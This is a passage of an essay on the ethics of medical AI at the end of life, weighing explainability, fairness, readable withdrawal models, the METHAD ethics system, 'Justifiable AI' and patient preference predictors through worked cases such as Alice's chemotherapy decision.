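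Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses a study in which researchers trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans. Each was more than 82% accurate, but LIME marked partly different brain regions for each. Hildt finds this counterintuitive, since a doctor would expect the same disease to show up in much the same places. LIME may have described the networks badly, or, if Rudin is right about Rashomon sets, the networks may really have used different regions and done equally well. Two algorithms could likewise agree on palliative care for Alice, one because of her liver and the other because of her weight loss. Even with a perfect explanation of either algorithm, or with readable models, she still wouldn't know which fact about her illness ought to matter.

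### Fairness and the duty to explain

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *“Just” accuracy?* that explanations are needed because people are entitled to a fair procedure, whether or not explanations improve predictions. Those affected should be able to see the grounds of a decision, check it for bias and hold somebody responsible for it. Rueda and colleagues also accept that accuracy matters a great deal if justice is about outcomes, because an accurate system sends scarce treatment where it will do most good.

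Their example is the allocation of donated livers. Most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a score that combines three blood measurements. A newer British system uses 28 facts, seven about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to estimate who would benefit most. It is harder to follow, but each fact still has a weight that people can inspect. Neural networks may predict more accurately who will survive the first 90 days after a transplant, but people cannot see how much each fact counted. Developers can leave out a patient's ethnicity, occupation and address, but some combination of clinical facts may act as a proxy for them. A patient may be passed over for a liver and die without anyone being able to find out whether such a proxy affected the decision.

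A hospital could look for some of this bias without any explanation of the advice, by comparing the system's errors across groups. But such an audit covers only the groups that somebody thought to compare, and it can't show whether an individual patient's address counted against her. Here Rueda and colleagues have identified a use for explanations that accuracy figures can't replace.

Their argument is about scarce resources, so it applies most directly to rationing. If an algorithm decided that Theo should lose his expensive drug, his parents would have the same complaint as the patient passed over for a liver. When doctors call a treatment futile, stopping it may not benefit anyone else. But the hospital may still overrule the family, and it would be odd to owe them reasons only when another patient stood to gain. Alice has a weaker claim to reasons because nobody is refusing her chemotherapy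 and she can reject the advice.

Rueda and colleagues do not rule out black boxes. They object less to an opaque system that only sets the order in which patients get intensive care beds, provided everyone will get one. They also cite research in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability, but tended to give up interpretability when the two conflicted in allocating scarce medical treatment. In citizens' juries, most jurors preferred accuracy for kidney transplants but explanations for criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues reply that a referendum can't settle an ethical question. That is fair, but they also warn that unexplained systems could lose public support, and this evidence counts against that warning.

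Some proponents of this view say that when nobody can explain the algorithm, the hospital and the people who made the decision should explain why the hospital adopted the system, what precautions the developers took against bias and which ethical criteria guided the allocation. A patient could then receive good reasons without anyone learning how the network worked. This concession brings these proponents close to critics who think a system's workings are the wrong kind of information to give a patient.

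Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors owe it to their patients to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment if asked. Patients who understand bad news are less likely to deny it, and those who know why they are having a treatment are more likely to persevere through its side effects. A doctor who relies on a black-box system can't even tell a patient which facts about her led to the recommendation, whereas a doctor prescribing lithium could.

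Chan allows doctors to use a black box as a "co-pilot" when they can confirm its suggestion for themselves, much as a writer uses a spelling checker. Bob can't confirm the algorithm's recommendation, because his own judgment favours chemotherapy. Chan would let him either keep to his own advice or tell Alice that the algorithm's advice differs from his and leave the choice to her.

Chan also makes an exception for patients in dire straits, who have little to lose if their doctor cannot explain a recommendation. Chan models the exception on experimental therapies, where a desperate patient consents to try something new because nothing else has worked. But a patient who follows advice to stop treatment may lose the time she has left, so the exception would support an unexplained suggestion of a new drug for Alice much better than unexplained advice to forgo chemotherapy. If it applied to everyone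 in dire straits, it would cover Alice and most intensive care patients whose doctors are thinking of withdrawing treatment, and the rule would rarely apply at the end of life.

### A readable model of withdrawal

The Amsterdam model of decisions to continue or withdraw treatment is the kind of model these critics want. Thoral and colleagues, who cite Rudin, chose a form that doctors could read. They invited 75 intensive care doctors to take part in the experiment, and 36 finished it. The model's weights come from those doctors' 900 answers, 25 from each.

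The twelve criteria are the expected further stay in intensive care, whether the patient is deteriorating, age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, suffering, expected lasting damage to the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and gut, and the values of the patient or family. Each has levels numbered from 0, and an option's score *V* is its constant plus each weight times the patient's level. Withdrawal scores 0, and e⁰ is 1, so the predicted share of doctors who would continue is

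e^*V*(continue) ÷ (e^*V*(continue) + e^*V*(trial) + 1)

The patient in this invented case is a 70-year-old man with a frailty score of 3–4. Before he fell ill, he could have expected to live another one to five years. He is neither improving nor deteriorating, and his suffering is limited. His doctors expect him to be left with mild heart failure (class II on the New York Heart Association scale), moderate lung damage and slight to moderate disability from brain damage (2–3 on the modified Rankin scale). He might find this life acceptable. Every other criterion is at level 0.

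| | Level | Continue | One-week trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| No improvement | 1 | +1.250 | +0.282 |
| Age 70 | 2 | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty 3–4 | 1 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Life expectancy 1–5 years | 1 | +0.487 | +0.341 |
| Mild heart failure | 1 | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Moderate lung damage | 1 | −1.330 | −0.396 |
| Disability from brain damage | 1 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
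| **Score *V*** | | **1.358** | **1.038** |

"No improvement" raises the scores because it is compared with deterioration, which is level 0. The exponentials of the scores are 3.89 for continuing, 2.82 for a trial and 1 for withdrawal, which add up to 7.71. The model therefore predicts that about 50% of the doctors would continue, 37% would try another week and 13% would withdraw.

If he would most likely find the expected disabilities unacceptable, and nothing else changes, the score for continuing falls by 3.28 to −1.922 and the score for a trial falls by 1.94 to −0.902. The exponentials are then 0.146 for continuing, 0.406 for a trial and 1 for withdrawing. About 9% of the doctors would continue, 26% would choose a trial and 64% would withdraw.

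Anyone can repeat this with another entry, such as his age. With his other entries at their original values, the predicted share for withdrawal is 3% if he is 55, 13% if he is 70 and 37% if he is 85. Frailty, life expectancy and organ damage have their own entries, so his age raises the share separately from them. His family can see this and ask the doctors to justify it.

The family could also ask whose opinions they are looking at. Thoral and colleagues published separate weights for the 26 specialists and the ten fellows, who were still training in intensive care. For the same man of 70, the specialists' weights give 21% for withdrawal and the fellows' weights give 2%. Ten fellows are too few for a precise figure, and frailty was the only criterion on which the groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, the family might want to know about the difference,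 which the combined figure of 13% does not show.

Doctors can even learn from the weights that they are wrong about what influences their decisions. In the planning sessions, doctors suggested that the expected length of stay would matter, but it had no significant effect on the answers.

An added explanation would give a less complete picture. If a hospital hid these weights and described the model from outside, it would find that the change in values raises the share for withdrawal by 51 percentage points for the man of 70, but by only about 10 points, from under 1% to 10%, for an otherwise identical man of 40. The weights on values are the same for both men, and the difference arises because the younger man's age keeps the score for continuing high. Someone who couldn't see the weights might wrongly conclude that the model gives less weight to a younger man's wishes.

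Being readable does not make the model a good predictor. Thoral and colleagues report a McFadden's ρ² of 0.25, which they call a good fit. This statistic compares the model with pure guessing, using the logarithm of the probability that each gives to the doctors' actual answers. The totals are −716 for the model and −989 for guessing, and the model pays a penalty of one for each of its 26 weights and constants:

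ρ² = 1 − (716 + 26) ÷ 989 = 0.25

On average, the model gave the answers the doctors chose a probability of about 45% (a geometric mean), compared with one in three for guessing. That still leaves plenty of disagreement among doctors that the twelve criteria don't capture. The 45% also measures how well the model fits the same answers used to set its weights, and all the patients were hypothetical.

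Thoral and colleagues accepted some of the misfit to make the model easier to read. They kept evenly spaced steps for age, life expectancy, and lung and kidney damage, although the answers suggested that the effects of these factors are not evenly spaced. Going from age 40 to 55 therefore lowers the score for continuing treatment by exactly as much as going from 70 to 85. Rudin could fairly reply, though, that a table with a separate weight for each age band would still be readable.

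Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot show why a criterion matters. The doctors may have marked older patients down because they thought such patients recover less often, or because they felt that someone of 85 has already had a fair share of life. The weight on age is −1.85 in either case, but the difference matters to the patient. Better evidence could correct a mistaken belief about recovery, whereas the idea of a fair share is a value judgment that a patient of 85 is free to reject.

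Thoral and colleagues also warn that the model may reinforce majority opinion. They try to limit this by displaying the percentage of doctors who would choose each option without presenting any option as advice. A doctor who favours withdrawal for the man of 70 will still see that 87% of colleagues would not withdraw yet. The percentages also reflect the choices of doctors rather than patients. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the general public was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal, and they recommend testing the model with the public and with patients' groups.

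Putting ethical concepts into the model does not solve this. Hildt describes a proof-of-concept system that recommends whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment. Its developers trained it on 69 published cases from clinical ethics committees, and it agreed with ethicists on 75% of the test cases. The system is a network of 21 labelled factors with 54 weighted links, and users can see how much "autonomy" or "patient's best interest" contributed to each recommendation. Hildt objects that the developers defined these terms poorly and that people from different cultures may understand them differently. A family could see that their father's "best interest" counted heavily against using a ventilator and still not know what the developers meant by the term.

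## The view that the advice must be justified to the patient

Suppose Bob obtains a perfect explanation of the algorithm's advice and can tell Alice which entries in her record led it to recommend palliative care. Alice could still ask him why palliative care is right for her. Muralidharan and colleagues think her doctor owes her an answer, and that he may give reasons the algorithm never used.

### The argument

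Their starting point is shared decision-making, in which the doctor supplies medical knowledge, the patient supplies her values, and they reach a decision together. The argument runs as follows:

1. What benefits a patient depends on her circumstances and priorities as well as on her illness.
2. A treatment decision should therefore fit her values. If no option fits them well, it should be the one that fits best.
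3. Authority over her body belongs to her, so she must also be able to see why the decision fits.
4. A black box gives no account of how its recommendation relates to her values, and knowing what the system maximises does not supply one.
5. A doctor who simply follows the recommendation is therefore being paternalistic, even if it happens to suit her.
6. An explanation would seldom help, because what led the system to a recommendation is usually not what makes it right for her.

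They conclude that the advice needs a justification that the patient can assess.

To support the first step, they describe Hal and Sal, who both have cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them another six months, with a good deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and is not waiting for anything. Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. The treatment would have the same medical effects on both, but it would make the rest of Hal's life worse and the rest of Sal's better.

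The third step needs a separate argument. A doctor could find out what Sal cares about and choose chemotherapy for her without her understanding why. Muralidharan and colleagues say that patients who understand why a treatment suits them are more likely to keep to it, but this matters less when the advice is to forgo a treatment. Their main reason is autonomy. A patient who lives by her own values has to make choices based on them, and she can't do that if someone else works out what follows from them and tells her only the answer.

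They distinguish three senses of "justified". Good evidence justifies a belief epistemically, and fit with Alice's values justifies a decision normatively. To justify a decision interpersonally, one person explains to another why the considerations in its favour support it. The explanation may contain no new facts. Alice knows that she wants to see the birth, and Bob may have told her how long she is likely to live with each treatment, but somebody still has to explain how these facts bear on the decision.

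A decision can fit a patient's values, and she can have good evidence that it does, without the decision being justified to her. In one example, a doctor who has known his patient for thirty years recommends a treatment without discussing it and tells her to trust him, because he knows what she cares about. The decision does fit her values, so it is normatively justified, and she has good evidence of the fit because she knows how well he knows her. Muralidharan and colleagues still find his conduct authoritarian, because he has set himself up as the one who decides about her body. If they are right, even an algorithm with a perfect record of matching patients' values would not be enough, and reliabilists such as Durán are wrong to think that good evidence of fit is all a patient needs.

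Bob is more open than the doctor of thirty years, who has reasons but keeps them to himself. Bob admits that he has no reasons to give and tells Alice that his own judgment favours chemotherapy. If the older doctor's fault is that he won't talk, Bob is less at fault. But Alice is worse off than the older doctor's patient in another way, because she has no grounds for thinking that anybody took her priorities into account.

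### Why knowing the system's goal is not enough

Bob knows that the algorithm's developers trained it to maximise QALYs, and that Alice cares about something else. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that he would often be misled if he followed the algorithm when its goal matched the patient's and ignored it otherwise.

Their point is easier to see with some invented forecasts. Palliative care again offers Alice four months at a weight of 0.8, or 3.2 quality-adjusted months. A system that maximised QALYs would recommend it on any of these forecasts for chemotherapy:

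| Forecast for chemotherapy | Quality-adjusted months | What suits Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, moderate discomfort (weight 0.4) | 2.8 | Chemotherapy, since she would probably see the birth |
| 5 months, mild discomfort (weight 0.6) | 3.0 | Probably palliative care, since she would miss the birth either way |
| 7 months, severe pain (weight 0.1) | 0.7 | Probably palliative care, if she could not bear the pain |

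Bob should set the recommendation aside on the first forecast, but on the other two he would be rejecting advice that suits Alice by her own standard. Following the algorithm when the goals appear to match is no safer. A system that maximised length of life would recommend chemotherapy to gain a fifth month, although Alice wants the extra time only if it gets her to the birth.

If Bob follows the algorithm by reflex, he imposes a choice on Alice, a danger Muralidharan and colleagues call machine paternalism. If he assesses its advice using only what he already knows, they think the advice is useless because he might as well ignore it. But this overlooks that when a reliable system disagrees with Bob, he has a reason to repeat a scan, ask a colleague or reconsider his prognosis for Alice, even if he doesn't know the system's reasons.

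A more serious difficulty is that Bob and Alice could decide without a recommendation if a system gave them reliable forecasts of survival and discomfort, which are enough to tell the rows of the table apart. Muralidharan and colleagues give two replies. The first is that systems such as Watson for Oncology already make value-laden recommendations and developers are unlikely to stop building them. That is a reason to set conditions on such systems, but it does not show that patients are better off with them. The second is that somebody, perhaps the doctor, should also be able to see why a forecast is sound. They set that question aside, and London would answer that a good track record is enough.

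### Asking for the patient's values first

If the problem is that the algorithm ignores Alice's values, its developers could add them. McDougall (2019) proposed this in *Computer knows best?* after studying Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments by how long patients survived free of disease. Long life is a reasonable goal, but not every patient shares it, and the screen did not show doctors that the ranking depended on that goal.

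McDougall thinks a patient's values should determine the ranking, and that it is too late to bring them in when doctor and patient discuss the ranked list. A patient who is first shown a list ordered by survival has to argue for any option lower down. McDougall therefore calls for value-flexible AI, which would rank treatments by each patient's own goals. She adds that many doctors already fail to involve their patients, and that a system that required a patient's goals as input might prompt them to do so. Her paper led to an exchange with Ezio Di Nucci, which *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits.

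Developers could make Alice's algorithm value-flexible by asking her how much seeing the birth is worth to her. Call this *m*, measured in months of full health, and use the earlier invented chances of being alive in six months, 25% with palliative care and 55% with chemotherapy:

- palliative care: 3.2 + 0.25*m*
- chemotherapy: 2.8 + 0.55*m*

Chemotherapy comes out ahead if *m* is more than about 1.3. Alice would presumably give up more than six weeks of good health to meet her granddaughter, so the recommendation would change.

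A system can take account of something a patient cares about, such as a coming birth in the family, only if somebody thought to ask about it. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that this leaves developers with a dilemma. If they try to cover everything a patient might care about, the questionnaire will be too long for any clinic. Even 20 considerations make 190 pairs to weigh against each other, and the right weights may vary with circumstances, as when a patient would accept moderate discomfort but not severe pain. Her answers may also go out of date. A patient who does not want another six months of life may change her mind when she learns that her daughter is pregnant. If developers standardise the values instead, the system will misjudge people whose values are unusual, including those who reject the ethical framework behind the questions.

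A system built on a language model might avoid the long questionnaire by asking Alice what she hopes for and pursuing only what bears on the choice between two treatments, much as a good doctor does. The stronger objection is that even if a value-flexible black box made a recommendation that fitted Alice's values perfectly, its record would be her only evidence of the fit, as with the doctor with thirty years' experience.

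*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* raises the different worry that doctors may stop deliberating themselves if they believe the designers have dealt with the ethics. People who have never met Alice would then decide what to ask her and how to combine her answers.

### An algorithm trained on ethics cases

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, the proof-of-concept system whose ethical terms Hildt found poorly defined. METHAD takes some of a patient's values as inputs and uses three of the four principles that the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medicine: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Meier and colleagues left out the fourth, justice, because countries disagree about how to distribute care fairly. METHAD therefore considers one patient at a time and cannot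 advise on rationing.

A doctor, ideally with the patient, enters 20 facts, including how much the treatment might lengthen or shorten the patient's life, how it might affect her quality of life, how likely each effect is, and what would happen without treatment. The patient moves a slider to show whether she cares more about a longer life or a better one, and she states how much risk she would accept. If she lacks capacity, the doctor enters how well any advance directive applies to the situation and how well the surrogate knows her wishes.

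These facts feed into a network of labelled factors. For each factor, the network adds up the values of the factors linked to it, each multiplied by the weight of its link. It then uses an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1, and repeats the process until the numbers settle. The final number runs from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly for it, and 0.5 or more counts as a recommendation to treat.

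Meier and colleagues set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose answers come closest to the desired ones, combines them and makes occasional random changes. The desired answers came from published collections of ethics cases. Where a collection gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach.

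For testing, they divided the cases into three different pairs of training and test sets, with a third of the cases held back each time, and trained ten models on each. On average, the models agreed with the desired answer in 92% of the cases they had learned from. The 75% that Hildt cites is the average for new cases, and it hides large differences between types:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on new cases |
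|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| All types, including three not shown | 69 | 75% |

Each test set contained only four or five cases of withholding or withdrawing, so the 83% is a rough figure. Agreement is also a crude measure. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists answered 0.6, while 0.55 counts as right if they answered 1. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that ethics committees' decisions are not objectively correct, so the scores measure how well METHAD imitates ethicists.

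The system made an alarming error when competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness refusing a blood transfusion. Its output for treating them anyway was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most training cases, a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects had gone with a recommendation to treat, and the system had not learned that a competent refusal can outweigh both. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy settled the matter. But a right to refuse treatment is meant to override other considerations, not just outweigh them most of the time. Meier and colleagues could have programmed it as a rule. They had decided against a rule-based system because such systems handle unclear cases badly, but competent refusal is one of the clearest cases in medical ethics.

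In the title of a commentary listed by PhilArchive, Aurelia Sauerbrei, Nina Hallowell and Angeliki Kerasidou call this kind of system a technically sweet solution to a non-problem. That description seems fair when a competent patient refuses treatment. Evidence on the harder cases is scarce. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review, analysed 44 publications, only one of which was based on empirical research. Most of the 44 refer to METHAD or to an early preference predictor.

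METHAD's slider would also serve Alice badly. If she moved it towards a longer life, the system would count every extra month in favour of chemotherapy, including a fifth month that did not get her to the birth. If she moved it towards a better life, the system would give too little weight to the sixth month. Muralidharan and colleagues still regard METHAD as a useful basis for the kind of system they want, because users can adjust the weights. But they think it lacks a second component, to explain to a patient why its recommendation might be right for her.

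### Good advice reached on bad grounds

Hal, who has settled his affairs, is also the example in the argument that explanations give patients the wrong kind of information. In this version, an algorithm recommends palliative care for him, and LIME shows that it gave a lot of weight to his playing badminton. For some reason, badminton players in the training data were often people for whom palliative care maximised QALYs. Hal can't tell whether badminton is a proxy for something that matters or whether its weight only reflects researchers overvaluing the ability to play one's favourite sport.

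Palliative care is right for Hal, and would be even if he had never played badminton. Chemotherapy would give him six more months but cause tiredness, nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite. Hal loves food and would not want to spend his last months unable to enjoy it. He would agree if someone explained this to him, but if he hears only about the badminton, he may reject the advice as absurd and choose chemotherapy, which would make him worse off.

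Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use philosophers' terms for the same distinction. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what makes the act right. They argue that explanations added to a black box are supposed to give motivating reasons but at most give normative ones. They also describe a black box that predicts when patients will die. Explaining to a patient how it reached its prediction would not settle whether it was good for her to hear the date. On their view, people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* proposes a similar test for tools whose workings nobody can see.

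*Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares such a system to a hammer, since we ask whether someone did a good job with a hammer without asking how it works. The comparison supports dropping the demand for explanations, but it doesn't support a demand for justification, because someone who wants a shelf put up can see whether the job is good, while Hal can't see in advance how his last six months will go.

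A patient might still feel alienated from advice that a machine reached on bad grounds. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that knowing some people have supported the abolition of slavery for bad reasons does not weaken anyone else's support for it. Hal and his doctor would be acting on good reasons, namely the facts about chemotherapy and food, so it would be irrational for Hal to reject palliative care because of the badminton. They add that keeping irrelevant and distracting information from a patient is not paternalistic.

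The reply works if Hal already has conclusive reasons for palliative care, as opponents of slavery have for abolition, but many patients are less sure. A patient who finds the choice close may lean towards palliative care partly because a system with a good record recommended it. If she learns that the recommendation depended on badminton, she has grounds to give it less weight, so the information is relevant to her decision. A doctor who hides it because the patient might respond badly also behaves rather like the doctor of thirty years.

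An example from Babic and colleagues also supports this view. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system does not always produce trust. But people would be right to distrust this system, and they would know about the sports car rule only because the system is transparent.

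### Justifiable AI in Alice's case

Muralidharan and colleagues call the system they want Justifiable AI. Nobody has built it. It would have two parts, a black box that makes the recommendation and a second system that writes an argument for it. They take the idea from an existing program that names the species of a bird in a photograph. A second program then compares a general description of, say, a Western Grebe with a description of the photograph, and writes down why the bird is one. The features it cites may not be those the first program relied on. In Alice's case, Justifiable AI would work like this:

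1. Bob enters Alice's medical details. The black box has no entry for the granddaughter.
2. The black box recommends against chemotherapy.
3. The second system, built on a language model, writes one or more possible justifications. Here there is only one: chemotherapy would extend Alice's life by only six months and would moderately reduce its quality.
4. Bob checks that this fits the facts of her case and established medical knowledge.
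5. Alice looks at the value judgment in it, which is that six months are not worth moderate discomfort. She disagrees, because those months would let her attend the birth.
6. Bob sees that her reason defeats the justification. They set the recommendation aside, and Alice has chemotherapy.

Alice could see from the argument which of her values mattered to this decision, so she did not have to fill in a long questionnaire. She supplied the one that the black box had no input for. If the argument had included the claim that chemotherapy would cause severe pain, or that she would probably die before the birth anyway, she might have accepted palliative care and known why.

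The weakness is in step 3. The language model may have taken the argument's forecast of six more months with moderate discomfort from what usually happens to patients with Alice's cancer. Suppose the black box had found a pattern in her blood tests associated with early failure of chemotherapy, so that five months in all was the better estimate. A black box might outperform Bob largely because it can find such patterns. The language model could still write the textbook argument, and Bob would find nothing wrong with it. Alice would then reject palliative care because of a survival figure that was wrong for her, go through chemotherapy and miss the birth.

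Alice refuted one argument for palliative care, but there may have been a better one. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that the second system could write several arguments, and one of them might mention early failure. Bob would still not know whether that argument applied to Alice. A justification can't safely leave out what the black box detected about her prognosis, though it need not include how the black box weighed comfort against time, since Alice will weigh those herself. Developers could avoid the problem by having the system report tested forecasts for each treatment and basing the argument on those, but Bob and Alice might then be able to write the argument themselves.

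A related objection is that an argument the system did not use is a mere rationalisation, which a good enough writer can produce for any recommendation. Babic and colleagues compare the situation with an appeal court, which assesses whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover the judge's true motives. The comparison is limited, because courts set aside even a well-written judgment if they learn that the judge took a bribe. Babic and colleagues leave open whether anyone should automate justifications.

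The harm a rationalisation does depends on whether its readers can tell when it defends a wrong recommendation. Of the 150 invented patients about whom doctor and system disagreed, the system was right about 100. Suppose a second system writes an argument for every recommendation, and doctors and patients accept 90 of the 100 arguments for correct ones. If they reject 35 of the 50 arguments for wrong recommendations, they accept 105 recommendations, of which 90, or 86%, are correct. If they reject only 5 of the 50, they accept 135, of which 67% are correct. In the second case the arguments have not helped them tell good advice from bad, and there is evidence that fluent reasons can mislead.

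Rationalisation could also hide discrimination. Suppose a black box recommended palliative care more often to patients from poor districts. Close cases have respectable arguments on both sides, so the second system could give each of these patients an argument she would accept, while giving patients from richer districts equally good arguments for chemotherapy. No individual patient would have cause to complain about the reasons she was given. Only an audit or an explanation would reveal the pattern, so the fairness argument of Rueda and colleagues still holds even if every patient receives a justification.

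### Patients who defer and patients who cannot choose

Some patients do not want reasons. Alice might tell Bob that she is tired, that the algorithm has a better record than he has, and that she would like to do what it recommends. A competent patient may refuse chemotherapy for any reason or none, so presumably she may refuse it because she trusts an algorithm. The charge of authoritarianism does not apply either, since nobody has taken the decision away from her. The thirty-year doctor's silence would also look much less objectionable if his patient had said at the start that she would rather he chose.

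Muralidharan and colleagues say that patients are entitled to understand why a decision fits their values, and a person can usually waive an entitlement. Their view then requires doctors to offer a justification, but patients may decline to hear it. Alice would still need to know what she was deferring to, so Bob should tell her that the algorithm maximises QALYs and had no information about the birth, and how often it is right when it disagrees with doctors. If she defers after hearing this, the lack of a justification is a poor reason to stop her. But if she defers because she assumes the algorithm took her granddaughter into account, she has made a mistake that Bob could have corrected.

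Patients without capacity are a harder problem for this view, and they are the majority in intensive care when doctors consider withdrawing treatment. An unconscious man can't be given reasons, so the natural extension is to give them to his surrogate. If a system recommended stopping ventilation because he would be left unable to recognise his family, his daughter could compare that reason with what he used to say about such a life. She might know that he would have minded pain far more. This is what Alice does in step 5, and it would help the daughter reach a substituted judgment instead of approving a number.

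The daughter is involved for a different reason, though. Alice is entitled to see the fit because the body is hers. The daughter has no such authority over her father, and is consulted because she has evidence of what he would have wanted. If his doctor of thirty years had better evidence, it would be much less offensive for the doctor to say "trust me" than it was with a patient who could speak for herself. Much of the objection to relying on good evidence of fit alone therefore no longer applies once a patient has lost capacity.

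Some patients have partial capacity. Meier and colleagues let users record capacity as marginal or moderate, because people who cannot make a decision can often still express a preference. A woman with dementia might not follow an argument about survival rates but could understand that a tube would stay in her arm, and say that she would hate it. Her doctors can give her that part of the justification.

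A newborn such as Paula has no values by which to judge an argument for stopping treatment. Her parents can ask whether the argument shows that stopping is in her interests, but they are then no longer judging it from her point of view. An unconscious adult with no directive and no relatives did have values, but nobody present can judge an argument by them. A prediction of what he would have chosen may be the only evidence of his values that his doctors can get.

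## The view that a prediction of the patient's own choice is enough

Surrogates who try to decide as the patient would have decided are already making a prediction. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates two parts of substituted judgment, the factual question of what the patient would have chosen had she been able to, and the moral claim that doctors should follow that choice. Anyone who accepts the moral claim has some reason to want the most accurate answer to the factual question, even if a machine supplies it.

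Hubbard and Greenblum accept this conclusion. They argue that AI predictors should replace relatives as decision-makers if the predictors are more accurate and less biased, according to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). Earp and colleagues would rather use a predictor to help relatives decide.

In American intensive care units, only about 5% of patients can decide for themselves whether doctors should withhold or withdraw treatment, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*.

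### How often relatives are wrong

Researchers measure surrogates' accuracy by asking a patient what treatment she would want in a hypothetical illness, and separately asking her surrogate to predict her answer. In one scenario, she has been in a coma for months after a stroke, cannot breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

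Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy either.

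Surrogates were right 68% of the time in the 2006 review, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. That result doesn't support a general claim that their error rate is as high as a half, as some accounts say, or that their accuracy seems to "hover around chance", as Earp and colleagues write. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) collects studies of imagined dementia and similar conditions, and gives a median accuracy of 71%. The lowest result was 33%, but three-quarters were 64% or higher.

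There is another sense of "chance" in which the harsher claim is sometimes true. A study of stroke treatment that is also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* put four scenarios to 200 pairs. The first offered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise if surrogates gave just as many yeses and noes but matched them to patients at random:

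κ = (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the fourth scenario, about joining a clinical trial, it was −0.02. Across all four scenarios, the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, yet they showed little sign of knowing how their own relative differed from other patients. The percentage of correct predictions, whether by a relative or a machine, means little until we know how evenly the patients' choices were divided.

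The finding that conversations don't help is less settled than the review suggests. In one of the dementia studies, which had only 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), however, reports that discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

All these figures come from hypothetical illnesses. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suspect that surrogates predict less accurately in real cases, when they are grieving and have to take in complicated medical facts. They add that several studies found physicians even less accurate than surrogates.

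### Three designs

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler made the best-known proposal for a predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey a large sample of people about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in imagined situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, her doctor would enter her characteristics and condition, and the model would return the probability that she would want a particular treatment. The doctor and surrogate would consider this figure together.

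Shalowitz and colleagues had already given the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD who has severe Alzheimer's disease and develops pneumonia. They think that if 90% of similar men would not want antibiotics in his circumstances, this is strong evidence that he would not want them either. An unconscious patient can't answer questions about her attitudes, so a doctor would often have little to enter except demographic facts like these.

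Earp and colleagues would fine-tune a large language model on information about the individual patient. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller collection of texts so that its output reflects them. These texts could include the patient's emails, blog posts and social media posts, her medical records and past treatment decisions, and her browsing and purchase histories. She might also have filled in questionnaires about treatment, or made a series of choices designed to show which trade-offs she would accept. If she had left too little material, relatives could answer questions about her. Developers could give medical material more influence by repeating it more often in training than, for example, her purchase history.

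This predictor would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how she would want the decision made (including how much say her family should have), and how certain and strong these preferences were. Her surrogate and doctors would see the estimates, ideally with her prior consent.

Earp and colleagues illustrate the difference with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might predict that most young women like her would not, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that S probably would.

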